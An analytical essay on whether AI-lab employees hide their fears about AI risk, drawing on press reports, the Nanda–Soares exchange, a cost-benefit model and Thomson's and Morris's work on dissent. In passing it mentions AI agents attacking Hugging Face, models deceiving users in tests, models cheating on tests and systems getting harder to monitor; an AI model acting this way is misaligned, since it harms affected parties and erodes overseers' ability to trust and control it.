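Signed letters avoid the doubt about anonymity, but they don't show why other employees didn't sign. Nolan reported that more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development. So at least that many were willing to support the idea under their own names or through a verified signature. Some of those who didn't sign will have disagreed, and others may never have seen the letter.

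### Employees with nothing to hide

Many people at these companies say little about catastrophe because they don't expect one. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (February 2026) reported that most people at the companies remained confident that they could steer the technology without damaging society or destroying large numbers of jobs. The newsletter gave no figures, so this is a reporter's impression, much like "many employees" in the November article. The two reports are compatible, since a majority can be optimistic while a large minority is alarmed.

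Even at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for worrying about AI, concern is uneven. Zvi wrote in his blog post *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that talking to its technical staff can be very different from talking to people at other labs, and that they show a much greater sense of responsibility. But he had also met plenty of people there who think the problems are ordinary and Anthropic will muddle through because it is better run than its rivals. Coxon was even more critical of his former colleagues at OpenAI, who in his view "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". If he is right, they have little concern to hide, so his testimony is evidence of concealment by some senior people and of a lack of concern among many others.

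Employees who resign over safety don't necessarily privately fear human extinction. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, resigned and publicly complained that AI companies aren't nearly careful enough. But according to Zvi, he isn't especially worried about existential risk and has more mundane concerns.

Other employees say publicly that they are frightened. In February 2026, while working at OpenAI, Hieu Pham wrote on X, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing" (quoted by Axios). According to Holod, arguments about p(doom) were already familiar among staff at Google, OpenAI and Meta by mid-2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) published his thoughts about safety-minded people working at AI companies just before he joined Anthropic. He showed the post to Anthropic's communications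 staff first, but said that he was speaking only for himself. Outsiders can't tell whether that step changed the post. Anthropic did at least hire someone who had chosen to discuss the question publicly.

It is also hard to tell whether an employee who sounds much more worried this year than last year was hiding her view or has formed it since. Pham's word "finally" described a change in how he felt, so any earlier silence on the point wasn't concealment. The same may be true of many others. Andrew Curran, who comments on AI, wrote that attitudes among the people he knows at labs began to shift in June 2026, and he attributed this to what they were seeing in internal tests. IBTimes UK, which reported his remarks, cautioned that they rest on personal experience. But if he is even partly right, some of the alarm that surfaced in September was only a few months old.

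### Who ends up speaking

Journalists hear from employees who want to talk, and these people are unlikely to be typical. Suppose a company has 4,000 employees and only 5% of them think it should stop training new models. That is 200 people, and a well-connected reporter could find two dozen of them. She could also find two dozen if half the company held that view. The resulting articles would read much the same, so adding more anonymous sources does little to show how common a view is.

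People who resign in protest are even less representative. They are more worried than most of their colleagues, less hopeful about changing the company from inside, or better able to afford losing the salary. Coxon gave up unvested shares but already owned some in OpenAI. A colleague with the same fears and a mortgage might have stayed and said nothing, and the press would not have reported her views.

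The public testimony therefore probably exaggerates how alarmed the average employee is. It may also make strategic reticence look rarer than it is. An employee who keeps quiet to keep her influence has good reason to avoid reporters, and she won't resign if she thinks she is doing some good in her position. So the people who best fit the definition are the least likely to appear in this evidence. Others may describe them, as Coxon did, but he could only describe the ones who confided in him.

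Selection may also explain Marks's remark about seniority. CNN recalled that people unhappy with OpenAI's approach to safety left to found Anthropic. Its most senior employees include people who joined because they were worried, while the hundreds who arrived later may have come for the pay or the interesting work. Concern would then rise with seniority at Anthropic even if senior people knew nothing that the others didn't. Senior people may also worry more because they have seen the newest models and internal test results. Checking for the same pattern at Google or Meta, whose founders had other reasons for starting them, would help distinguish these explanations.

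### Why people keep quiet

Coxon's only comment on motive in his post is that executives and senior researchers choose their words "to sound sensible". He doesn't say why they want to sound sensible. An executive might want officials to act on her warning, or worry that her old classmates will think she has joined a cult, or be concerned about the share sale. With any of these motives, she would speak just as carefully in an interview and sound just as frightened in private, so Coxon could have heard everything he reported without learning her reason.

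According to Nolan, Marks said companies keep building something their staff fear because of commercial pressure and the belief that less responsible competitors would otherwise get there first. This could explain why employees keep working but not why they would keep their fears from the public, since a person could accept those reasons and still tell every interviewer that she puts the chance of extinction at 20%.

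Anonymity is also weak evidence of motive, since it protects the salaries of Mills's sources as well as their influence. Coxon spoke plainly as soon as he left, as one would expect if he had kept quiet to preserve his influence, but he may instead have resigned soon after becoming alarmed, without having held back his views. He told his interviewer that he finally left because AI systems had been getting harder to monitor while competition pushed the companies to move fast, according to Free Press Journal.

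The timing of the September posts is suggestive, but it fits more than one explanation. Zvi called Coxon the tipping point for a "preference cascade", in which people who have been hiding a view start to voice it once they see others doing so. Hubinger and Marks did post within hours of him. If they had held back earlier because they didn't want to be the odd ones out, Coxon's post would have removed that reason, and their silence would have been closer to preference falsification than to strategy. But they might instead have been waiting strategically until a plain warning would get a serious hearing, and decided that the time had come when Coxon's post reached tens of millions of readers. It is also possible that neither had been holding back, and that they posted that night only because a colleague had said something true and people were calling it a stunt.

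The best evidence of motive would be an explanation from someone who had kept quiet. The commenter under Soares's post who admitted to hiding a wish that AI development would stop came close, but that is one person, who may never have worked at a lab. People have argued publicly for years about whether insiders should stay quiet, so the possible reasons are well known. It is much less clear which of those reasons, if any, Coxon's senior colleagues had in mind when they spoke to the press.

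## The argument from influence inside the company

A safety-minded employee may keep quiet in public because she expects to do more good by persuading her colleagues. Suppose she tests new models for dangerous behaviour and privately believes that every lab should stop training more capable ones. If she says so on a podcast, she will annoy executives whose support she needs the next time a model fails her tests. The public may hardly notice, since famous scientists have been saying similar things for years. So she talks about her tests instead, and hopes the executives will listen to her later.

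Keeping influence inside the company is a good reason for an employee to stay quiet about AI risk only if she can change what the company does in ways that make a catastrophe less likely. Speaking bluntly in public must also reduce that ability, and one more person doing so must do little good outside the company. Even then, she may be wrong to keep quiet, because the small benefit of speaking out can still outweigh a small loss of influence.

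### Nanda and Soares

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Nate Soares argued about this at length in 2025, in the comments on Buteau and Bagiński's *Safety researchers should take a public stance*. The post urged worried lab employees to say publicly that they would prefer a ban on AGI to the present race. Nanda said he wouldn't, partly because he disagrees. He doesn't think a ban is politically achievable or that governments would carry it out well, and he doesn't think alignment is so hard that every other plan is doomed. He also gave a reason that would apply to someone who did want a ban. He thought that if he called for one, either nobody would notice and it wouldn't matter, or people at his lab would notice, resent the trouble it might cause and become harder to influence.

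Soares replied that most officials are confused about whether the race to superintelligence is real and whether it is dangerous, and that they look to the labs for signs. They hear lab staff acknowledge risks but almost never say that the world would be better off if everyone stopped, themselves included. He had heard several elected officials remark on this. He called the argument for hiding one's views to keep influence "not necessarily wrong, but it seems really sketchy to me". If everyone at the labs accepts it, officials never get the warning that might have made them act, and the insiders' low expectations of government come true. He also thought the statement could be useful even if a ban was unachievable, because someone who says she would prefer a halt tells officials how bad she thinks things are, and they may respond more sensibly in other ways.

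Nanda doubted that a few more lab voices would change much when Geoffrey Hinton was already saying such things and the labs' chief executives weren't. He would have been "pretty shocked" if more than 50 lab employees, out of thousands, had been willing to join in. Even if half of all lab safety staff did, he expected the other half to disagree, so officials would still see experts divided. His guess about the numbers looks shakier now that more than 1,300 lab employees have signed the July 2026 letter. The letter asked for much less than a halt, so it doesn't prove him wrong, but staff were evidently more willing to sign a public letter than their silence in 2025 suggested.

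Soares then suggested a smaller goal. He thought that even 12 respected people inside one lab could widen the range of views their colleagues felt able to voice, and that this might eventually make it easier for the lab's leaders to speak. Nanda liked this aim but thought public statements were a poor way to pursue it. He would rather write an internal memo and try to get colleagues talking about it, or post the most convincing examples of alarming AI behaviour in channels that many of them read. He warned that this would be extremely hard, and could harm the cause if done badly. Soares agreed that for a researcher with little public profile, an honest attempt to change minds inside the company is probably worth more than a public statement.

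Soares said that researchers on podcasts about alignment convey a lot of cheerful optimism and none of the horror that a chance above 5% of destroying humanity ought to produce. He wanted them to mention in passing, in a friendly tone, that the whole situation is ridiculous and that stopping would be better, and then continue the technical conversation. He compared this to the Roman senator Cato, who is said to have ended his speeches on any subject by calling for the destruction of Carthage. Nanda expected that a researcher who did even this would probably lose permission to give interviews, perhaps after a warning, and he found that unremarkable in a large company.

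Many of the most eminent people in the field say publicly that the race is dangerous. Soares doubted that researchers could do much to steer a company from within if it wouldn't let them spend ten seconds agreeing publicly. He also thought the company would be engaged in "alignmentwashing", in which the presence of alignment researchers makes reckless work look responsible. If all the alignment researchers resigned and blamed the race, he said, officials would be much more likely to ask what was going on. Nanda was less sure, because the many engineers who do this kind of work only to improve a product wouldn't quit, and a company could easily present their work to officials as alignment.

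Nanda also thought Soares was reading too much into a media policy, because the people who approve interviews have little to do with the engineers who choose training methods, the security staff or the executives who make the biggest decisions. An insider can learn which of these people are open to persuasion. Soares agreed that companies are incoherent in this way, but said this was a reason to contest a warning from the press office. The warning might only be bureaucratic habit, and contesting it would make senior people decide whether the company meant it.

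Nanda is right that a strict press office is weak evidence of whether a training team will adopt a safer method. But some employees hope to influence much larger decisions, such as whether to release the company's best model or stop training the next one. The executives who make those decisions also care a lot about the company's image. If they can't tolerate a researcher's passing remark on a podcast, they seem less likely to give up billions of dollars because that researcher asks them privately. Soares's doubts therefore apply most strongly to employees with the most ambitious plans for influence.

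Nanda worried that if someone spoke out, senior figures would come to think worse of safety researchers in general, "viewing them as radical troublemakers". He assumed that this had already happened to some extent, after several waves of safety staff left OpenAI and after what many people perceived as an attempted coup there, when the board briefly removed Sam Altman in 2023. On this view, a researcher who speaks bluntly also reduces her colleagues' influence. Nanda wasn't very worried that a lab would fire someone for speaking, because that would create a martyr.

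### When speaking is worth the loss

Nanda and Soares disagreed partly about amounts, so it helps to write the trade-off down. Let V be how much an employee's work inside the company reduces the chance of catastrophe. Let d be the share of V that she would lose by speaking bluntly in public, and let s be how much her speaking would reduce the chance of catastrophe through its effect on everyone else. She should speak if

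s > d × V

Suppose that V is 0.01 percentage points, meaning that her career inside the lab has one chance in 10,000 of averting a catastrophe. All the numbers here are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If speaking would reduce her influence by 30%, d × V is 0.003 percentage points, and she should speak if she thinks speaking would do more good than that. Even this small loss, three chances in 100,000, amounts to 240,000 lives on average if the catastrophe would kill eight billion people.

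A safety researcher deciding whether to speak publicly about AI risk has to compare two tiny effects, the one she would have by speaking out and the one she has inside the company. One more public voice would hardly matter, but by the same standard, one more safety researcher at a company with thousands of employees hardly matters either. She could easily round the outside effect down to zero while taking the inside one seriously, because she sees her own work every day.

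Now suppose fifty such employees speak together. If each still loses 30% of her influence, they give up 0.15 percentage points between them, and their statement has to be worth more than that. But managers can't easily sideline fifty people whose work they need. If d falls to 5%, the statement only has to be worth 0.025 points.

This can reverse the answer even if fifty voices are merely fifty times as useful as one. Say that each voice is worth 0.001 points. An employee who speaks alone then loses three times as much as she gains, and so do fifty employees who each lose 30% of their influence. If they each lose only 5%, they gain 0.05 points and lose 0.025. So each of them may be right to stay silent by herself, though all of them would do better to speak together. (A crowd may also persuade people whom no single speaker could, which would make the case for joint speech stronger.)

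Multiplying by fifty assumes that the employees' contributions simply add up. If they are a lab's entire safety staff, losing their influence could do more harm than this total suggests, because nobody would be left to take up their arguments. The harm could be smaller if they mostly repeat the same advice and executives only need to hear it from one person they trust.

Nanda's worry about colleagues can shift the result the other way. If one employee's remark makes executives listen 1% less to a hundred other safety researchers, and each of them has the same V, the company's safety work loses another 0.01 points, more than three times what the speaker loses herself. This may be the best argument for reticence in the exchange, since she can't accept that loss on her colleagues' behalf. But her remark may also make it easier for those hundred people to be frank with their managers, and she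 should count that too, although nobody has measured either effect.

Losing her job wouldn't necessarily mean losing all of V. One participant in the exchange thought that a researcher who left over this could do similarly good or better work elsewhere. If she could achieve 0.007 points at a nonprofit, she would lose 0.003 by leaving, the same as if she stayed at the lab with 30% less influence. She may do just as well after leaving if another lab hires her, but much worse if her research requires access to unreleased models that she can no longer get.

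The inequality also treats speaking as a single act, but d is much smaller for some ways of speaking than for others. A researcher who posts that her company's leaders are gambling with everyone's lives can expect a larger d than one who mentions on an obscure podcast that she wishes the race would stop. Nanda thought a remark in an obscure place might well go unnoticed at the company. But outsiders may not notice it either, so s and d tend to rise together.

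### How much influence candour costs

Employees have to guess at d, and fear may lead them to guess too high. A former researcher at OpenAI and DeepMind, apparently Richard Ngo, joined the exchange to say that he used to agree with Nanda but now agreed with Soares. He recalled "a vague miasma of fear" about talking publicly while he was at OpenAI, and to a lesser extent at DeepMind. In hindsight, he thought there were often no concrete consequences worth fearing. Even during a period when he was roughly indifferent about staying at OpenAI, he was scared of making people angry enough to fire him.

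He had changed his mind after thinking about how people decide that a statement would be bad publicity. He came to believe that very few of them act on their own opinion of it, and that almost everyone watches what everyone else seems to be watching. An employee who keeps quiet to avoid upsetting her colleagues therefore gives them one more reason to think the subject is taboo, and they do the same for her. If he is right, the employees' caution partly creates d, and a few people who speak honestly could lower it for the rest.

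His example was Washington, where he said people had tried to build influence quietly until ChatGPT arrived and a large shift in acceptable opinion displaced that approach. Another commenter pointed out that this example doesn't support him very well, because ChatGPT was a public demonstration of what AI could do. It suggests that new evidence changes people's minds, but it doesn't show that someone's bravery would. A better example would be a shift in opinion caused by public letters such as the 2023 extinction statement. The commenter thought that letter had a good amount of impact but didn't know how much.

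Nanda replied that most safety researchers have no public profile, so their colleagues don't track what they say publicly. Someone who wants to break a taboo inside the company can state her true views in a company-wide chat channel, where hundreds of colleagues may read them but journalists won't. This seems right for most employees, but the argument is weaker for someone like Nanda, who has an audience outside the company.

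How much speaking openly harms an employee's position also varies between labs. An Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable wrote in the same discussion that a global moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement on the status quo. This person regularly said such things inside Anthropic without finding it particularly harmful, but wouldn't expect the same at other labs. Evan Hubinger's case in September 2026 also suggests that the harm is limited at Anthropic, since he stayed in his post after warning about extinction. An OpenAI employee wrote that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe seems really bad, and mentioned having been "repeatedly loud and explicit" about it. All of these people chose to speak, though, so they probably expected little harm, and the sample leaves out employees who expected more.

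Writing an internal memo can also put an employee's job at risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose account Zvi reviewed in *OpenAI #8*, says he wrote a memo calling OpenAI's security badly inadequate, shared it with some board members after a serious security incident, and received a formal warning for doing so. OpenAI fired him in 2024 over a document he had shared with outside researchers, and he says he was told at the time that the memo was a major reason. OpenAI has disputed that his concerns led to his dismissal. If his account is accurate, he got into trouble partly for taking a warning to the people responsible for supervising the company. Nanda thought the firing had gone pretty badly for OpenAI and hoped the labs had learned from it.

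Perhaps the most useful thing an employee can do about d is measure it. She could begin with a mild statement that she believes, see how her manager reacts, and then try a slightly blunter one. If nothing happens, her estimate of d was too high. Ngo suggested a bolder approach, looking for statements so plainly reasonable that firing someone for them would be unjust. The firing would then show the public what the company is like, so she would have achieved something even by losing her job. But he was thinking about open punishment. If an executive quietly stops inviting her to meetings, which is much closer to what Nanda feared, she has nothing to show a journalist.

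### What insiders have been able to change

A great deal depends on V, because an employee without influence has none to protect. An employee can affect her company in several ways, and public candour threatens some of them far more than others. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with social impact, that safety research should usually make models more useful, because it aims to make models do what people want. The company then has a commercial reason to adopt the results. An engineer who needs a model to stop cheating on its tests will probably use a method that works, even if the press office dislikes what the researcher who invented it has said in public.

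That makes d small for this kind of work, but it may also make V small. If safer methods are also better for business, the company might have developed them without her. Nanda anticipated this objection and thought that work that mainly advances safety still differs from work that mainly makes models more capable. The employee should count only what wouldn't have happened without her, or would have happened too late.

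Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that his team's main difficulty is now getting obviously useful things adopted inside a complicated organisation, rather than working out the ideal approach. This suggests that an insider who works out whom to ask can get the company to adopt some safety measures. Doing so takes patience and goodwill, which an employee could lose by causing a scandal. But Shah also gave an example of influence from outside. He considered the work of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that develops ways to keep AI systems under control even if they turn out to be untrustworthy, to be some of the most useful external research, and Redwood's researchers can say what they like about the labs.

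Teaching is another kind of influence that doesn't depend on executives' approval. Nanda had mentored about 50 people in four years, and his interviewer thought seven of them were now doing important work at frontier AI companies and several others were in government or regulatory roles. A blunt remark from him about the race wouldn't undo that influence. But he said he was more optimistic about influencing particular senior decision makers, and that kind of influence is the easiest to lose.

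There is little public evidence of safety staff changing senior decisions. Jan Leike co-led the OpenAI team that was meant to work out how to control superintelligence, so he had about as much formal standing as a safety researcher can get. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for quite some time, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Anthropic's delay to part of a model's training, which its spokesperson mentioned in November 2026, may better support the argument from influence. But the spokesperson didn't say whether employees had brought it about, and the summer's incidents may have contributed as much as employees did.

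An employee whose edits appear in a company document could also easily think that she has changed the company's plans when she has changed only the wording. In 2023 Altman shared a draft of his essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* with Soares, who commented on it privately and later published his comments, with Altman's edits marked, in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*. Altman had cut some text and rephrased other parts so that they left room for more views, sometimes including Soares's own. But Soares didn't think that Altman had engaged with his arguments enough to change his position on the important disagreements, and guessed that this was partly because his comments hadn't been blunt enough. Soares was an outsider, though, and this was a single exchange, whereas an employee may have years to persuade her colleagues.

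Publicity has sometimes worked quickly. In May 2024 reporters revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, threatening to take back shares they had already earned. The company abandoned the practice within days. The policy was an unusually easy target because it was embarrassing and simple to drop, whereas OpenAI would lose its business if it halted training. Still, the case shows that a few outspoken people can sometimes get a result that nobody had obtained quietly.

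None of these cases gives a reliable estimate of V, and better ones may be hard to find. Newspapers report loud resignations, but when an executive drops a dangerous plan because someone he trusts objected to it over lunch, neither of them is likely to tell a reporter. The record therefore probably understates quiet influence, but the same lack of evidence lets an employee believe in her own influence for years without anyone being able to correct her. She could at least keep a private list of the decisions she tried to change, what happened to each one, and whether the company would have done the same without her. If the list is nearly empty after three years, she would give up very little influence by speaking out.

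### Influence saved for later

Many people who stay quiet give way on this release so that executives will listen to them about a more dangerous one later. James Thomson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, saw the same reasoning among officials who doubted the Vietnam War. They gave way on one issue to be effective on the next, which Thomson called the "effectiveness" trap in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968). People took an official seriously because of his effectiveness, and the most ominous thing a colleague could whisper about him was "I'm afraid Charlie's beginning to lose his effectiveness." Thomson saw even rich and famous men, whose place in history was secure, stay silent because they didn't want to lose their connection with power.

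Waiting is a trap because the reason for it never goes away. Saved influence has value only if the employee eventually uses it, but she can always tell herself that a more important occasion is coming. With AI this will usually be true, since each new model tends to be more capable than the last. Suppose her whole value to the world lies in one decisive objection she might make later, worth 0.01 percentage points. If there is only a one in five chance that she will make it, the expected value of her future influence (V) is 0.002 points. If speaking now would reduce that value by 30% (d), she should speak now if doing so is worth more than 0.0006 points.

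Thomson described one occasion when saved influence might have mattered a great deal. In the summer of 1964 President Johnson told his chief advisers to prepare as wide a range of options on Vietnam as possible, to consider after the election. They converged on bombing the North and presented it with two alternatives that nobody could take seriously, in effect blowing up the world or running away. Thomson considered this the government's last and most important missed chance to get out. He thought that a president more confident in foreign affairs could have asked harder questions and used his electoral victory to reduce American involvement.

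Nanda could fairly say that he isn't recommending this, because he wants safety researchers to argue loudly with their colleagues, whereas the officials in Thomson's account held back inside the government as well as outside it. But Thomson also described officials who did argue. When George Ball, the undersecretary of state, expressed doubts about the war, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate and periodically asked him to speak his piece. The escalation went on, and Thomson supposed that Ball felt good about having fought for what was right and the others about having given him a full hearing. Thomson admitted that he had felt the attraction of this role himself, when a senior employer at the White House called him his "favorite dove".

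Thomson called this process the domestication of dissenters, and something like it could easily happen at an AI company. A safety researcher might present her objections before every release to executives who listen carefully, thank her and release the model. She would have access and respect, and everyone would consider her influential. Thomson acknowledged that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier, and she could say the same about herself. Her influence can be judged by whether her objections ever change anything.

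The White House also used its doubters for public relations, because they were best able to soothe doubting intellectuals. One of Thomson's colleagues, whom he called a brilliant and humane doubter, spent three quarters of his working days on this. Among other things, he met delegations of outraged Quakers, clergymen, academics and housewives so that they wouldn't bother busy policymakers. A lab's most thoughtful safety researcher is likewise a natural choice to speak to a worried journalist. She may sincerely regard this as part of her influence inside the company, even though the company is using her influence to reassure outsiders.

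Thomson's essay is one insider's account of one war, so it can't show how often people fall into the trap. He thought American officials rarely resigned in protest partly because they had nowhere to go, unlike ministers in a parliamentary system, who can return to the back benches. AI safety researchers have more options than those officials did, because after leaving a lab they can often find work on the same problem at a nonprofit, a university or a rival company.

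Some people in AI policy noticed a similar pattern early on. A commenter on *AI #35*, an issue of Zvi's newsletter, recalled hearing from effective altruists in the field that the "pragmatists" supported strong regulation but weren't allowed to say so, and would come out for it when the time was right. The commenter thought an extremely good time had already arrived, and that the account was "likely wrong, or at least oversold". In the 2025 exchange, another commenter found it hard to imagine that the leaders of a company that punishes employees for telling the truth would become sane and listen to them in a crisis.

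However, a crisis can change what executives are willing to hear. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Dario Amodei used the incident to argue for slower development. People whom lab leaders already trusted could presumably influence what happened next more than people who had left two years earlier. Nanda had also expected internal persuasion to become easier as AI became more frightening. So waiting isn't always self-deception, but an employee who plans to wait should be able to say roughly what she is waiting for and notice if it has already happened.

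The economist Albert Hirschman considered the same problem in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, which distinguished between leaving an organisation (exit) and staying to complain (voice). Complaints carry more weight when managers think the person complaining might leave. Hirschman drew on Thomson's article and argued that an official dissenter loses power because everyone can predict what he will say, and because he has in effect given up his strongest weapon, the threat to resign in protest. An employee is in the same position if her managers know she will stay whatever they do.

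Hirschman also saw why such people stay. Someone who is unhappy with a shop can go to another and forget about it, but an official who resigns over a disastrous war still lives in the country fighting it. The worse he expects things to get, the more important it seems to stay and prevent the worst. This is even more true of an employee who thinks her company might kill everyone, since she can't escape that by quitting. Hirschman even suggested that when a powerful state is on a dangerous course, some spinelessness among its more enlightened officials may be useful, because a few of them will still be inside when the crisis comes.

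Joe Carlsmith wanted to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but worried that the job would limit what he could tell the public, so he settled the terms before joining the company in 2025. He needs approval for public writing about his work at Anthropic, but can otherwise write freely, including about AI, as long as he makes clear that he isn't speaking for the company. He keeps its communications staff informally updated on what he plans to write about AI. He acknowledged that social pressure could still restrain him, and said that being unable to do roughly the public writing he wanted would be a strong reason to leave.

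He was well placed to ask because he was an established writer whom Anthropic wanted to hire. A new graduate might not get the same terms. But applicants generally have more bargaining power before they accept a job than after, and they lose little by asking. Someone who gets such an agreement has reduced d before saying anything.

Carlsmith also planned to arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable leaving the company, and comfortable if its shares lost value. One reader of his post asked why he would accept shares at all, when his work might lead him to conclude that further training or deployment was unsafe. Refusing them would make it easier for him to reach that conclusion and for his managers to believe that he might resign over it. Few people would turn down that much money to make their objections more convincing, but an employee who accepts the shares should at least wonder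 how much of her patience with the company is due to them.

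## The argument that plain warnings cost credibility

Some employees keep quiet so that people outside the company will go on believing them. If a researcher tells a senator that AI may well kill everyone, he might stop taking her calls, and then she couldn't help him before an important vote. People who make this argument usually fear one of three things. Officials may decide that she is a crank. The public may take her warning as advertising, since a product that could end the world must be very powerful. Or people may believe her now, see nothing terrible happen, and ignore her when the danger is close.

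These fears have different remedies. An employee who fears looking like a crank can bring evidence, or wait until more famous people have said the same thing. If she fears sounding like an advertisement, famous colleagues won't help much, because they may own shares too. If she fears raising a false alarm, she should mostly worry about whether she is giving a date.

### How an honest adviser comes to shade her advice

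In *Political Correctness* (2001), the economist Stephen Morris showed how fear of losing credibility can keep an adviser from saying what she thinks, even if she cares only about good decisions. His example is a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to deal with racism. If she says so, the policy maker will think it more likely that she is racist and will discount her advice on other subjects. She may therefore recommend a policy she thinks is mistaken so that he will listen to her next time.

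In Morris's model, an adviser learns something about the world and reports it to a decision maker, who acts on it. The decision maker doesn't know whether the adviser shares his aims or is biased towards one answer. He later finds out the truth and revises his opinion of her before she advises him on a new question.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that the risk from AI is high. His adviser is equally likely to be honest or an alarmist who says "high" whatever she knows. Assume for now that honest advisers know the truth and tell it. (These numbers are invented, and Morris himself makes the two possible states of the world equally likely.)

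Out of 100 such advisers, all 50 alarmists say "high", and so do 15 of the 50 honest ones. Only 15 of the 65 who say "high" are honest, so hearing it from his own adviser lowers the official's belief that she is honest from 50% to 23%. The risk really is high for the 15 honest advisers, and also for 15 of the alarmists, who are right 30% of the time by luck. That makes 30 out of 65, so his belief that the risk is high rises from 30% to 46%. Her warning has some effect, but it more than halves her credibility. If she had said "low", he would have been certain she was honest, since alarmists never say it.

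This weakens her advice at their next meeting. Suppose the new question also has a 30% chance of a bad answer. If he thinks there is only a 23% chance that she is honest, hearing "high" again raises his estimate from 30% to 36%. If he were sure she was honest, it would raise his estimate to 100%. So an honest adviser who expects the next question to matter much more than this one is tempted to say "low" today, even though she knows the risk is high.

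But the official can work this out too. If every honest adviser says "low", he learns nothing about the risk from hearing it. He also learns nothing from "high", because only alarmists say it and they would say it whatever the risk. His estimate stays at 30% either way. The alarmists then have little reason to keep saying "high", since nobody believes them, and once they say "low" as well, he can no longer use the word to tell which advisers are honest. The honest advisers said "low" to protect their ability to inform him, but because they all did so, none of them can. Economists call this outcome a babbling equilibrium.

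Being proved right may not protect her reputation either. Morris's adviser has imperfect information, so suppose an honest adviser is right 80% of the time, and the official starts out 50% confident that she is honest. If she says "high" and the risk turns out to be high, that confidence falls to 44%, because an alarmist was certain to give that warning and an honest adviser might have missed the danger. If she turns out to be wrong, it falls to 17%.

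Morris proved that the adviser's message becomes uninformative if later decisions matter enough compared with the present one. He took some comfort from this, since the information is lost when it matters least. This is less comforting with AI, because someone who expects every new model to be more dangerous than the last will always think the later decision matters more.

An official's suspicion of his advisers also does some good, because it makes biased advisers more careful and helps him identify them. Morris therefore couldn't say in general whether the official would be better off without that suspicion.

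### When the model stops applying

Some changes to the model make honesty possible again. If the adviser can prove what she saw, the official doesn't need to guess at her motives. A researcher can't prove her feeling that the chance of catastrophe is 25%, but she could show the official a test in which an AI model deceived its users, and his staff could repeat it. It also helps if she dislikes lying in itself, because then she has a reason not to say "low" falsely, whatever the official believes.

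In another version of the model, the official thinks some advisers always exaggerate the risk and others always play it down. Neither answer then looks worse than the other, so an honest adviser can tell the truth. But Morris warned that this depends on there being only two possible answers. If advisers can choose from a range, they tend to give moderate answers to avoid looking extreme. This may describe AI company staff better than the simple model does. A researcher who is afraid of looking like a doomsayer to one listener and a salesman to another might well say that the risks are serious but manageable, whatever she believes.

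The argument for reticence also depends on officials suspecting people who warn them of alarmism. If an official instead expects company employees to play down the dangers of their products, an adviser who reports low risk looks biased, and one who gives a warning improves her reputation. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, extended Morris's work and found that unbiased experts sometimes state the offensive view to protect their reputations. This makes sense if listeners have become tired of careful experts, because an expert who says something awkward at least shows that she isn't managing her image.

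### What officials make of blunt warnings

Nate Soares has said for years that officials are more ready for plain talk than people assume. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he describes a dinner with an elected official in late 2024 at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping everyone out was a much bigger worry, and that it could start in as little as three years.

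The other guests had evidently misjudged their listener. But a politician who has dinner with Soares is not a typical one, and Soares admits that people sometimes tell him officials are only saying what they think their supporters want to hear.

He put more weight on the praise for his book. He and his co-author approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said there wasn't time. Well-known people they reached through remote connections also responded well. One connection ran through a friend's childhood friend, the son of a well-connected economist. Celebrities they emailed without an introduction mostly didn't reply, and most people working in AI declined to comment.

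Soares was open about these gaps, but he and his co-author chose whom to ask, and anyone who thought the book was mad could politely decline by saying they were too busy. One reader who recommended the post to others found its argument only moderately convincing because it relied so heavily on blurbs.

Most of the elected officials declined to comment publicly on the book, though some of them praised it in private. None of the members of Congress who praised it privately was yet willing to endorse it. They evidently didn't think Soares was a crank, but they may have feared that their voters or colleagues would think they were cranks themselves. An employee who hopes such people will act publicly has to worry about what they think others will tolerate, as well as what they believe.

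### The dispute over SB 1047

Soares and a friend who helped to draft SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, drew opposite lessons from its failure. Soares describes the bill as more or less a requirement that AI companies file annual safety reports, but it would also have required developers of the largest models to have a safety plan and a way to shut the models down. The friend thought that a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares, who had wanted the bill to be blunter about extinction, thought its point had not been clear.

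Soares's evidence was what politicians said about regulating AI. Senator Ted Cruz argued that it would put America behind China, and J.D. Vance argued that it would protect established companies from new competitors. Both treated AI as an ordinary young industry. Soares thought the bill had encouraged this, because people who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports. He called the mismatch "fishy" and thought listeners notice it.

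The friend thought the bill was too bold, and Soares thought it was too timid. Both theories predict that it would fail, so the veto doesn't show which of them was right, as Soares acknowledged. To find out, someone would have to put a bolder bill and a milder one before the same governor. Governor Newsom's explanation gives little support to either theory. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how risky their use was.

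A commenter asked Soares who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger, since the AI companies and investors who lobbied against it surely wouldn't have. Soares replied that, as far as he could remember, he had always expected a blunter bill to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he admitted that this might be hindsight. The disagreement was partly about what the bill was for. A drafter who wants a law passed this year has a good reason to leave out the word "extinction", while someone who thinks the law would be too weak to matter loses much less by including it.

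They also disagreed about why Washington later became more receptive. The commenter thought it was almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares agreed that this was partly why, but said congressional staff had received him well from the summer of 2023. He gave much of the credit to people who had been bluntly explaining the danger to members of Congress. Since the models were improving over the same two years, the timing doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

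### Briefings for lawmakers

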